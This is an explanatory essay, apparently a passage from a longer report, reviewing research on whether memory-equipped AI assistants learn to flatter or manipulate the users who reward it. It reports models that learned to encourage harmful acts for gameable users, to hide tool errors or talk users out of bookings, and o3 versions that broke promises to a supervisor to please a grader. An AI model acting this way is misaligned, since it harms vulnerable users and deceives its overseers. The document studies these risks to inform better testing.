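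Policy writers tend to focus on companies' incentives. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, compares AI memory with the targeting systems behind social media. She expects companies to use what they know about people to hold their attention, sell advertising and discourage them from switching to a competitor. These incentives matter to the argument about flattery only if they lead companies to reward answers in training for users' approval or time spent on the service, since both can vary with the user's profile.

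Bogen also points out that safety tests often examine a model separately from the personal information it will have in use. In the worked example, even a model that had learned to target gameable users would pass such a test. Without notes on the user, honesty earns the best ratings, so the model would answer honestly.

People usually tell different things to a doctor, a manager and a friend, which limits how much influence any one of them has. In *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, Gathoni Ireri (2025) argues that a general-purpose assistant blurs these boundaries, which makes its usefulness very hard to separate from manipulation. Ireri cites the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which alleges that ChatGPT's memory helped to build a psychological profile that kept him engaged. Ireri also cautions that it is hard to establish a causal link between memory and harm.

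Cues from a user's work, health and family can add more evidence than six notes from one conversation, because they are less likely to repeat the same remark. One design that Ireri recommends keeps each project's memory separate from the user's other chats, which would limit how many of these cues reach the model at once.

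## Can a model learn from short conversations which users to flatter?

Models have learned in simulations which users to flatter. The main evidence is an experiment by Williams and colleagues, published at ICLR 2025, in which models learned to single out gameable users. Each conversation had only one or two answers, so the result is evidence against the claim that short episodes prevent manipulation. It does not test the claim that annotators are hard to exploit, because the simulated users rated the answers themselves.

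### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which the answer that pleases the user can differ from the answer that serves them.

| Setting | Answers per conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
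| Action-advice | 2 | A user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political-questions | 1 | A user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings. Training never used the same one twice, so a model could not get good ratings by memorising individual users. A second language model, usually Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

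The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because users rarely compare two answers to the same question. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, so a batch of 160 gave ten of each. They trained the model on those labels, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

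They trained another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its maker had already given safety training. At the start, it behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations. When every simulated user was gameable, harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion weights.

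Episodes of one or two steps were enough to produce the harm the researchers report. They also tried episodes of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not rise much further. They blame their training method and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective over long conversations.

### When only 2 percent of users are gameable

Many people who ask a therapist about their gambling would rather hear a hard truth than be told to carry on, so the researchers mixed gameable and ordinary users in therapy-talk. Each prompt began with notes the model had supposedly compiled from earlier conversations, covering the user's name, age, job, relationships, current problem, history, habits of thought and character. These notes are much like the profile that a memory feature supplies.

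The researchers meant the groups to differ only in their character traits. They asked Claude for traits suggesting gullibility or overreliance on the chatbot for gameable users, and traits suggesting independence for ordinary users. One gameable user, an IT manager trying to stop smoking, "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". The groups' ratings differed in line with these traits. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) explains that gameable users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot validated their plans, while the others preferred compassionate answers that set boundaries.

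Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to act harmfully with them while treating the other 98 percent properly. In their summary of the work, Williams and colleagues add that gameable users received almost as much harmful advice at 2 percent as when they made up a larger share. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the proportion. At 2 percent, a company that trained on a million ratings would have 20,000 from gameable users, which is probably enough to learn from if the notes clearly distinguish those users.

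### Was the cue too easy?

The traits in this experiment came close to identifying the users who would reward validation. A critic in an online forum suggested describing the result as what happens when a model is trained on user feedback and "directly told if that user is easily manipulable". The critic called the work a toy demonstration and drew the simpler lesson that the user and the rater probably should not be the same person.

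Carroll, replying as micahcarroll, conceded that the trait labels were a poor choice that the team had made early and kept. But he argued that calling a user gullible is different from telling the model to manipulate them, and that the label probably made the model more careful. He also thought a model could work out for itself which users were gameable. In a two-turn conversation, it could first ask a question whose answer reveals what kind of user it is dealing with, then choose whether to manipulate them. Dana's assistant, for instance, might ask how she feels about the loan before mentioning the interest rate.

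Williams and colleagues tested several weaker cues in follow-up runs where half the users were gameable:

- **Clear first messages.** They removed the notes, but the user's opening message still made the difference fairly obvious. The model learned harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original traits.
- **Subtle first messages.** They removed the notes again and made the groups hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it could give only one answer, but had no trouble with two.
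- **Identical first messages.** The two groups opened with exactly the same words, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal the user's type. The model acted harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 percent with ordinary ones.
- **Favourite colours.** They put the notes back, but the groups differed only in whether the notes suggested a liking for red or for blue. Gameable users had details such as a red stethoscope cover worn for luck. The model again learned faster than it had with the original traits.

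The runs with subtle and identical first messages support Carroll's point about a second turn. In the subtle runs, the model could not learn enough about the user from a single message, but notes from an earlier conversation could have supplied the rest before its first answer.

The favourite-colour run gives the strongest evidence that the model learned whom to target from the ratings. Nothing in ordinary text links a liking for red with wanting encouragement to gamble, so that link existed only in the ratings, whereas a model might pick up from human writing the idea that gullible people are easy to mislead. The researchers' comparison between personalisation and backdoors also fits this run best, because the red stethoscope cover worked like a code word that unlocks forbidden behaviour, although no attacker had planted it.

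These follow-up runs still made the task easier than it would be in practice. The colour cue was perfectly reliable, and gameable users were common. A clue that raises the chance that someone is gameable to 90 percent when half of users are gameable would raise it to only about 16 percent when 2 percent are. The researchers expect the errors in the run with identical messages to depend on how common gameable users are. Their experiments show that a model can target gameable users who are rare when the cue is obvious, and ones who are common when the cue is weak. They did not test rare gameable users with weak cues, which is the combination most likely to occur in real profiles.

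### How realistic were the ratings?

The researchers also decided how the simulated users would rate answers, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in action-advice the user who takes the risk enjoys it and then rates the chatbot more highly. They argue that only a small minority of real users needs to resemble the gameable ones. People sometimes like having their views confirmed, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and they often cannot see what the assistant did for them.

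That is a reasonable defence of the booking result, because anyone can be fooled by an error they cannot see. It is weaker for targeting, which requires real people's ratings to vary with something in their notes. The simulation built in this connection and showed that a model can learn it through training, but did not measure how strong it is among real users. Its strength matters because companies do train on real reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on the "Love" reactions people gave to Meta AI's answers.

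Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real people, partly because deploying a chatbot that might encourage addiction would be unethical. They point instead to Wen and colleagues' experiment with human annotators. That support now looks less secure, because Carroll later said that he and others had tried to build on Wen and colleagues' paper and written up their results in a post whose title is a question about whether the paper's evidence is valid.

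### Eleven more models

The most direct follow-up had mixed results. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the original settings, leaving out booking. They trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, and half the simulated users were gameable. In therapy-talk, the notes still described the user's character, but in action-advice and political-questions, the model had to infer the user's type from how the message was written, such as how strongly the user seemed to want approval.

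In one action-advice example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot answers that "you'd be a fool not to try". When a new parent mentions smoking as a way to relax, the chatbot suggests ways to manage stress without it. So the chatbot can treat users differently even without a note that calls one of them gullible.

Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful answers to gameable users were than answers to ordinary users, and correlated the largest gap during training with model size. The rank correlation, which is 1 if larger models always show a larger gap and −1 if they always show a smaller one, was −0.84 in therapy-talk, but 0.81 in action-advice and 0.72 in political-questions. Larger models therefore tended to be safer when they played a therapist and read explicit notes, but more harmful when they played a general assistant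 and had to infer the user's type. In further experiments, they traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and the implicit cues. A plausible explanation is that larger models are better at detecting what a user wants, while the therapist role makes them more careful.

In the therapy-talk results, gameable users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, but also to safe answers that had a good tone or suited them personally. The larger models tended to find these safe answers. In Dana's case, an assistant might earn a good rating by taking the bakery seriously and kindly explaining that she should compare other lenders. Training is less likely to teach flattery when honest answers can be rated nearly as highly.

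The training method may matter too. The KTO set-up picked the best and worst answers from a large pool of users, so one unusual harmful answer could enter training if it scored very well. Eshuijs and colleagues instead sampled five answers to each prompt and compared them. This method can reinforce only answers the model already gives fairly often, so the model's earlier safety training has more influence. They found that this protection disappears in off-policy training, where the answers come from a source other than the model being trained, such as logs of an older assistant's conversations.

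All these models are far smaller than the assistants people use in late 2026. Since larger models did better in one setting and worse in the other two, the results don't indicate whether today's largest models would be more or less likely to target users.

### Remedies that sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on user ratings. The first was to mix in examples from public safety datasets, in which people had marked the better of two answers. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy-talk hardly fell. The model did score better on standard safety tests, which made the remaining harm harder to notice.

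The other approach used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a longer list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried adding the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and harmful behaviour remained.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy-talk, the judge recognised most harmful answers and eventually rejected almost all of the model's conversations. But the model kept learning from the borderline ones that got through, and went on to produce worse ones. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough if slightly worse answers consistently get better ratings among the examples that remain.

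In the booking-assistance task, the researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see tool errors and that hiding one counted as deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk people out of booking at all, and the judge missed this. In an example from Carroll's talk, a user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the model remarks that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. The user would discover a false booking on arrival at the latest, but might never suspect that this advice hid a tool error.

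An audience member asked Carroll whether a company could train a model to identify gameable users and then leave their ratings out of training. He had not tested this, but noted that the trained model's written reasoning sometimes picked out the traits that made a user vulnerable. The idea has some appeal because the company would remove the reward for flattering those users instead of searching for every harmful answer. But the company would also have to keep a record of who is easy to mislead and prevent the assistant from accessing it.

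### Why ordinary tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. One sycophancy test consists of quiz questions, some with a hint about what the user thinks the answer is. In the other, the model comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that the user may claim to like or to have written. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same as before training.

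Scores did sometimes rise when every user was gameable. A model trained on political questions became noticeably more sycophantic on the quiz, and Carroll admitted in his forum reply that the paper had been wrong to call that increase small. The tests could therefore detect some general sycophancy, but not targeting, because their prompts contained no notes about a gullible or dependent user.

Adding random user profiles to a test would help less than one might expect. Suppose a model never gave harmful answers before training, and afterwards gives them 80 percent of the time to the 2 percent of users who are gameable. The average rate of harmful answers rises by

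0.02 × 80 = 1.6 percentage points.

A change that small is hard to distinguish from chance variation. If a model gives sycophantic answers to 20 percent of the questions on a 1,070-question test, about the length of the quiz above, its score has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

A small test might include no gameable users at all. The probability that n randomly chosen profiles include at least one is

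1 − 0.98ⁿ.

A test with 20 profiles has only a 33 percent chance of including a gameable user. That chance first reaches 95 percent at 149 profiles. Even when a gameable user is included, the model answers that user properly 20 percent of the time. Testers therefore need 186 profiles, with one answer each, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, and they would still have to recognise that answer as part of a pattern.

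Testing a model before it is trained on ratings does not reliably predict whether it will learn to exploit gameable users. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would later do so. A sycophancy benchmark predicted the results well in action-advice, where models that started out less sycophantic later targeted these users less, but not in therapy-talk.

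### Keeping the question and swapping the profile

A better test asks the same question many times and changes only the notes. The quantity to measure for a question q is

gap(q) = P(harmful answer | q, notes A) − P(harmful answer | q, notes B),

where P is the probability of a harmful answer, notes A describe a user likely to reward flattery and notes B describe someone who is not. In the example above, the gap would be 80 points instead of 1.6. Two answers given with notes A would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one harmful one.

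Williams and colleagues compared the advice that a model trained with 10 percent gameable users gave to two versions of a simulated user called Pedro. He is a restaurant owner with a methamphetamine addiction who has been clean for three days and is struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small dose. When they changed only his character traits, making him willing to examine his addiction, it praised his three days and challenged the belief that he needed the drug for his job. Pedro's message was the same in both cases, so the difference in his notes probably explains the difference in advice.

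A single pair is only an illustration. A proper test would need many questions, with several answers to each, and the correct answers should not depend on the notes. Whether 11 percent is a fair rate for Dana's loan might depend on her credit history, but not on whether she dislikes being questioned. This is hard to arrange. In the smoking example from Eshuijs and colleagues, the aspiring fashion model asks whether to start, while the new parent asks for healthy ways to manage stress, so some of the difference between the two answers may come from the questions themselves.

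Whoever grades the answers should not see the notes. In some settings, the judge that Williams and colleagues used to measure harm counted encouragement as harmful only if the user was visibly gullible. A judge like that could score identical answers to two users differently for harm, and the model would appear to be targeting one of them when it was not.

If the gap appears when the test is run after training on ratings but not before, that is better evidence that training caused it. Comparing the model with one trained for as long on ratings that do not vary with the notes would strengthen that evidence.

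The hardest part is choosing which notes to test. The favourite-colour experiment shows that a model can learn a cue nobody would think to check, so testing only obvious words such as "gullible" and "lonely" could miss it. The company that trained the model could look for likely cues in its own data by finding which notes were most common among users who gave high ratings to flattering answers. Outside testers generally can't do this because they don't have the ratings or the profiles.

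In 2024, Carroll said that his team knew of no suitable, publicly available test for manipulation. Researchers have since developed more direct tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on questions about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Repeating such conversations with different stored notes would show whether a model uses those techniques more on some users than on others.

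A company could also run tests using the memories its assistant has stored about actual customers. When a forum commenter suggested this, one of the researchers replied that it would probably be cheap enough to do periodically for every user, and that it would catch some harmful behaviour but likely not all.

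## Where user ratings and stored profiles already meet in training

The simulated services combined notes about each user in the prompt with ratings from that same user. OpenAI and Meta have trained on reactions from real users, and several research teams have trained models on prompts that contain user profiles. It is less clear whether any company combines the two when it trains a product.

### The GPT-4o update

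The clearest public case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company thinks a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

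OpenAI was more cautious about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. One possible explanation is that ratings taught the model to flatter people whose notes suggested they would like it. Another is that the model became more agreeable with everyone, and notes on a person's plans and beliefs gave it more to agree with. OpenAI did not disclose whether the prompts behind the thumbs data contained users' memories or whether the ratings varied with those memories, and outsiders would need to know both to tell these explanations apart.

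OpenAI's release tests could not have shown whether a gain in user approval came from all users or from a small group who enjoy flattery. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but looked only at overall averages for thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Most automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

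OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of finishing the rollout, partly from user feedback, and restored the earlier version. That speed is reassuring when a model flatters everyone, but a model that flattered only 2 percent of users would probably attract far fewer complaints, especially if those users liked the flattery.

### Personas from real conversations

Researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University have published a method that deliberately trains models on user profiles. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that models should learn from ordinary use as well as from paid annotators. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model read each user's past messages and wrote a short profile, which the researchers call a persona, listing up to five points about how that person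 prefers an assistant to respond.

Two training methods used the personas. The rewriting method starts from messages in which users repeat an earlier request with feedback, such as asking for more detail. These made up about 27 percent of the messages in WildChat. The model revised its answer in response, and training favoured the revision over the original.

The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one using both the request and the persona. This scoring method needs no feedback from the user. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. If Dana's persona recorded that she dislikes having her plans questioned, a reassuring answer about the loan could score higher than with someone else's persona.

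Both methods use a form of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers. For a conversation x, a persona p, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training raises the average value of

log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log (π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the result responds to changes in the model. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β set to 1, σ gives 0.8.

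The persona appears in every term, so training changes how the model answers people with that kind of persona and may have less effect on its answers to others. This meets two conditions for learned targeting, because the prompt contains notes and the scores can vary with them. However, the scores for the 64 answers came from a reward model, not from the users. It estimated how well each answer suited the persona, much as an annotator who had read Dana's notes might try to judge on her behalf.

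Jin and colleagues applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used OpenAI's o3 to compare the results with ChatGPT's original answers. With a persona in the prompt, the model trained with the scoring method won 62.3 percent of comparisons on how well the answer fitted the user. A model trained on scores that ignored personas won 54.2 percent. But adding the persona to the prompt slightly lowered the first model's win rate on following instructions, from 46.8 to 44.7 percent. In a study with ten human judges, both methods beat the original Llama in more than 70 percent of comparisons.

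The rewriting method worked better with a few conversations from each of 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from ten users. This supports the argument that a model can learn a general rule for using profiles through brief encounters with many people.

The researchers had to filter the data heavily, because real conversations contain unclear requests and harmful feedback. They discarded revisions that scored lower than the original answer. They also removed pairs in which the rejected answer was too short or scored too low, or in which the two scores were far apart. Without filtering, the rewriting method's gain on their user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. These filters remove poor answers but not necessarily flattery. The reward model used to judge whether a revision is an improvement also takes the persona as input, so a well-written answer that tells the user what they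 want to hear could pass.

Most of the preferences were harmless. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5 percent preferred a serious, formal tone and 59.8 percent wanted expert-level answers. A profile limited to tone and length gives a model less to exploit than a note about someone's fear of failure. But Jin and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their results don't show whether it increased as personalisation improved.

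### Rewarding answers that fit the user

In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward based on whether its answers fit the user. They invented 1,000 users with jobs, relationships and health conditions, and gave them a total of more than 20,000 preferences. Most of the preferences come up indirectly, for example when a user asks for help with an email that mentions what they like to eat. The model reads a user's history, then gets a question that it can personalise only by using what the history reveals about that user.

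On 80 percent of the training questions, the model chose from four reasonable answers and earned a reward for picking the one that suited the user. On the rest, it wrote its own answer, and three copies of GPT-5 judged whether the answer reflected the user's known preference.

The researchers also trained the model to write its own notes. It read each history in eight pieces and updated a short memory after each one:

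Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁), and then answer = f(M₈, q).

Here Cᵢ is a piece of the history, Mᵢ is the memory after that piece, q is the final question, and f is the same model throughout. Every memory update that led to the final answer received that answer's score, so training reinforced notes that helped the model suit the user later. For Dana, these might include her remark about relatives who question the bakery. Because the conversations were written beforehand, the model could learn what to record about a user but could not influence that user.

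With this memory, a model with only 4 billion weights scored 55.2 percent on the multiple-choice questions and 60.7 percent on the written ones. GPT-5-Chat, without the special training, scored 45.6 and 46.2 percent. OpenAI's models averaged 48.9 percent when a preference matched a stereotype about the user and 33.0 percent when it went against one. Models may therefore miss many cues in a profile at first, but about 500 steps of reinforcement learning can make them considerably better at using those cues.

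Many of the questions have no single correct answer, so suiting the user is often right. The same reward could cause trouble with Dana's loan question, where the answer she hopes for may be wrong. The dataset includes some limits on personalisation. For example, users sometimes ask the assistant to forget a preference, and a model should not use private details such as phone numbers, but neither limit would prevent flattery.

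### Published methods and confirmed practice

| | Notes in the training prompts | Source of the ratings or scores | Confirmed use in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Not disclosed | Users, alongside OpenAI's other signals | Yes, but withdrawn within days |
| Jin and colleagues | Summaries of real users' messages | A reward model that read the summaries | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Invented users' histories, or the model's notes on them | An answer key and AI judges | No |

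As of late 2026, no major developer appears to have confirmed that it scores answers using a user's stored notes and trains a released model on those scores. Outsiders can't easily check whether any of them do this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies with closed models usually reveal even less.

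Companies' practice could still be close to the research. A company that wants its assistant to use memory well has an obvious motive to put notes in its training prompts. Researchers from Meta and Microsoft helped write PersonaMem-v2, and Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users.

Other researchers are also moving towards personal rewards. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) object that standard training uses one reward model for everyone, as if all users had the same preferences. Their method uses summaries of individual users instead. They report a 25 percent improvement over the best earlier personalised reward model and say the method also works well for new users. Commercial interest and good research results make it plausible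 that companies train this way, but they are not evidence that any company does.

### Do people rate flattery more highly?

Even if a company trained on both ratings and notes, the model would learn to target particular users only if some users reward flattery more than others. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that approved of the user's actions or one that disapproved.

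People rated the approving version's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But it also left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People can therefore rate answers more highly even when those answers may serve them badly.

The size of this preference is harder to interpret because the experiments had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people who would welcome tactful criticism might rate such an adviser poorly, so the result doesn't show how flattery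 would compare with a kind, honest answer. That comparison matters because some models in the simulated therapy setting earned high ratings with safe answers in a good tone.

The researchers also checked whether the preference for approval depended on people's demographics, personality, attitudes to AI or experience with it, and found no significant differences. If nearly everyone prefers approval, notes would add little. In personal conflicts, the worked example could even be reversed, because notes might help a model find the few people who want criticism.

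But finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that people's preferences are the same. Broad traits such as age and agreeableness are also much cruder than a note that someone hates being second-guessed. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, compares AI flattery to social media's "personalized feedback loops that learn exactly what makes you tick". The experiments did not test personalized flattery, because the model's instructions did not vary with the person's traits.

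Preference datasets are closer to the material that companies train on. In the three that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, much of the raters' preference for validation was for deserved agreement. When users made correct factual claims, raters favoured the more validating answer by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, raters in Community Alignment favoured the less validating answer by 7.7 points.

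Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if the users in a dataset are usually right, a model may learn that agreement earns a reward and then also agree with users who are wrong.

The effect of stakes differed between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, the margin rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers imagined being the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This may be because people want reassurance most when their own plans are at risk, and someone imagining the situation does not feel the same need. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

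### Scoring criteria that reward agreement

An automated judge can reward flattery even if no user asked for it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with scoring criteria, the gap in inappropriate agreement between models trained on opposite criteria grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the experiment ended. The "supportiveness" criterion had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

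The prompt for writing the criteria did not mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A company could make the same mistake by asking an AI to define a supportive answer and using the result without checking it.

When the researchers instead picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so the experiment does not indicate how often such accidents happen. The judge also had no user profiles. Jin and colleagues gave their reward model profiles but did not test for sycophancy. Combining the two designs would show whether a judge that values supportiveness scores agreement higher when a user's profile suggests they want it.

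### Models that learn what the grader wants

The argument so far has been that a model learns to flatter by getting good ratings for flattering answers. It could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader wants and providing it. Such a model might flatter a new kind of user, one it had never been rewarded for flattering, if it inferred that this user's approval counted.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions and users who prefer for-loops, which are two ways of writing the same code. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences.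 The researchers then calculated

grader gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is how often the model wrote comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model tended to side with the grader. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that simply wanted to help might otherwise assume that users like whatever the grader rewards.

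Later versions sided more with the grader, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Choices between users and leadership changed much less. In an honesty test from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for its task. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

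These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tests used coding tasks or similar work, not ordinary conversations. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, but they suggest that a model trained for chat may be most aware of what earns rewards in conversation.

This habit's effect on flattery would depend on who the model believes is grading it. If it expects an annotator who gives flattery low scores, it would probably answer Dana honestly even when she hopes for reassurance. But it would probably try to please her if it believes that her thumbs-up is the reward, and the notes stored about her would help it do so. Separate raters in training might therefore protect users less if the model later comes to believe that the user is grading it.

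In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the method could measure sycophancy. One of the researchers thought it could, but said the team had not explored other uses much. To apply the method to memory, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that users rate its answers, and another on documents saying that independent annotators do. Both copies would then answer Dana's loan question, with and without her notes. If the notes made only the first copy more reassuring, the likely cause would be its belief about who rates its answers.

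## Can influence that pays off in a later session be rewarded?

In the experiments described so far, the reward for a flattering answer came in the same conversation as the answer. Memory also lets an assistant's actions in one session affect its ratings in a later one.

An assistant with memory could win approval in three ways. It could use what it already knows about Dana to write an answer she will like now. It could collect facts that help it please her next time, by getting her to talk about herself or by choosing what to save in its notes about her. Or it could change Dana herself, perhaps by making her more dependent on its reassurance, so that she gives higher ratings in future. Collecting facts is often good service, as when a tutor notes which topics a student finds hard, but it becomes a problem when the facts help the assistant exploit someone.

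### Two sessions with Dana

Suppose Dana talks to the assistant on Monday and again on Thursday, and rates one answer each time. These numbers are invented.

| What the assistant does on Monday | Monday's rating | Thursday's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers her question plainly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Asks what frightens her about the bakery and stores the reply | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Encourages her to trust it more than her relatives | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

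If each rating rewards only its own session, the plain answer does best on Monday, and training makes the other two rarer. Training can still teach the assistant to use a note about Dana's fears on Thursday if there is one, but none of Thursday's 0.9 rewards the question that produced the note.

If training added the two ratings together, with Thursday's weighted by γ, asking about her fears would score higher than the plain answer when γ is above 1/3 (0.7 + 0.9γ > 0.8 + 0.6γ). Turning her away from her relatives would do so when γ is above 2/7.

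The assistant could still learn to ask such questions if users like being asked. If Dana enjoyed talking about herself and rated the question 0.85 on Monday, training would reinforce it for that rating alone, and the useful note would be a by-product. Training on users' immediate reactions can also discourage questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, models that Meta trained to earn Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. People tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the models learned to wrap conversations up.

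### When the person giving the ratings changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of how a system can gain by changing its user. They write the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the person judges each step as they feel at the time, the system maximises

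R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + ...

and its actions can affect each later θ.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob hates this at first, so the first step scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and each later step scores +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that looks three steps ahead will convert him. The researchers also prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change.

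Optimising over a longer period can also remove a bad incentive. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that optimises one step at a time keeps choosing it, while one that optimises over a longer period avoids it. OpenAI described a similar mistake in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A reward covering six months might penalise flattering Dana into a bad loan, provided she finds out it was bad.

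A short episode doesn't always protect the user's beliefs either. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human ratings to judging an interaction by the person's final state of mind. By that standard, converting Bob is the best policy even with a single step, because he is already a believer when he gives the rating. Credit across sessions therefore matters mainly for changes that lower approval today and raise it later.

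These examples are deliberately simple and use no data from real people. They show that such incentives are possible, but not whether a particular training method would respond to them.

### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this question with very small learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system changes the data it will later receive, for instance by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner tends to adopt the behaviour. In the Monday and Thursday example, an incentive to ask about Dana's fears is present, but scoring each session separately hides it.

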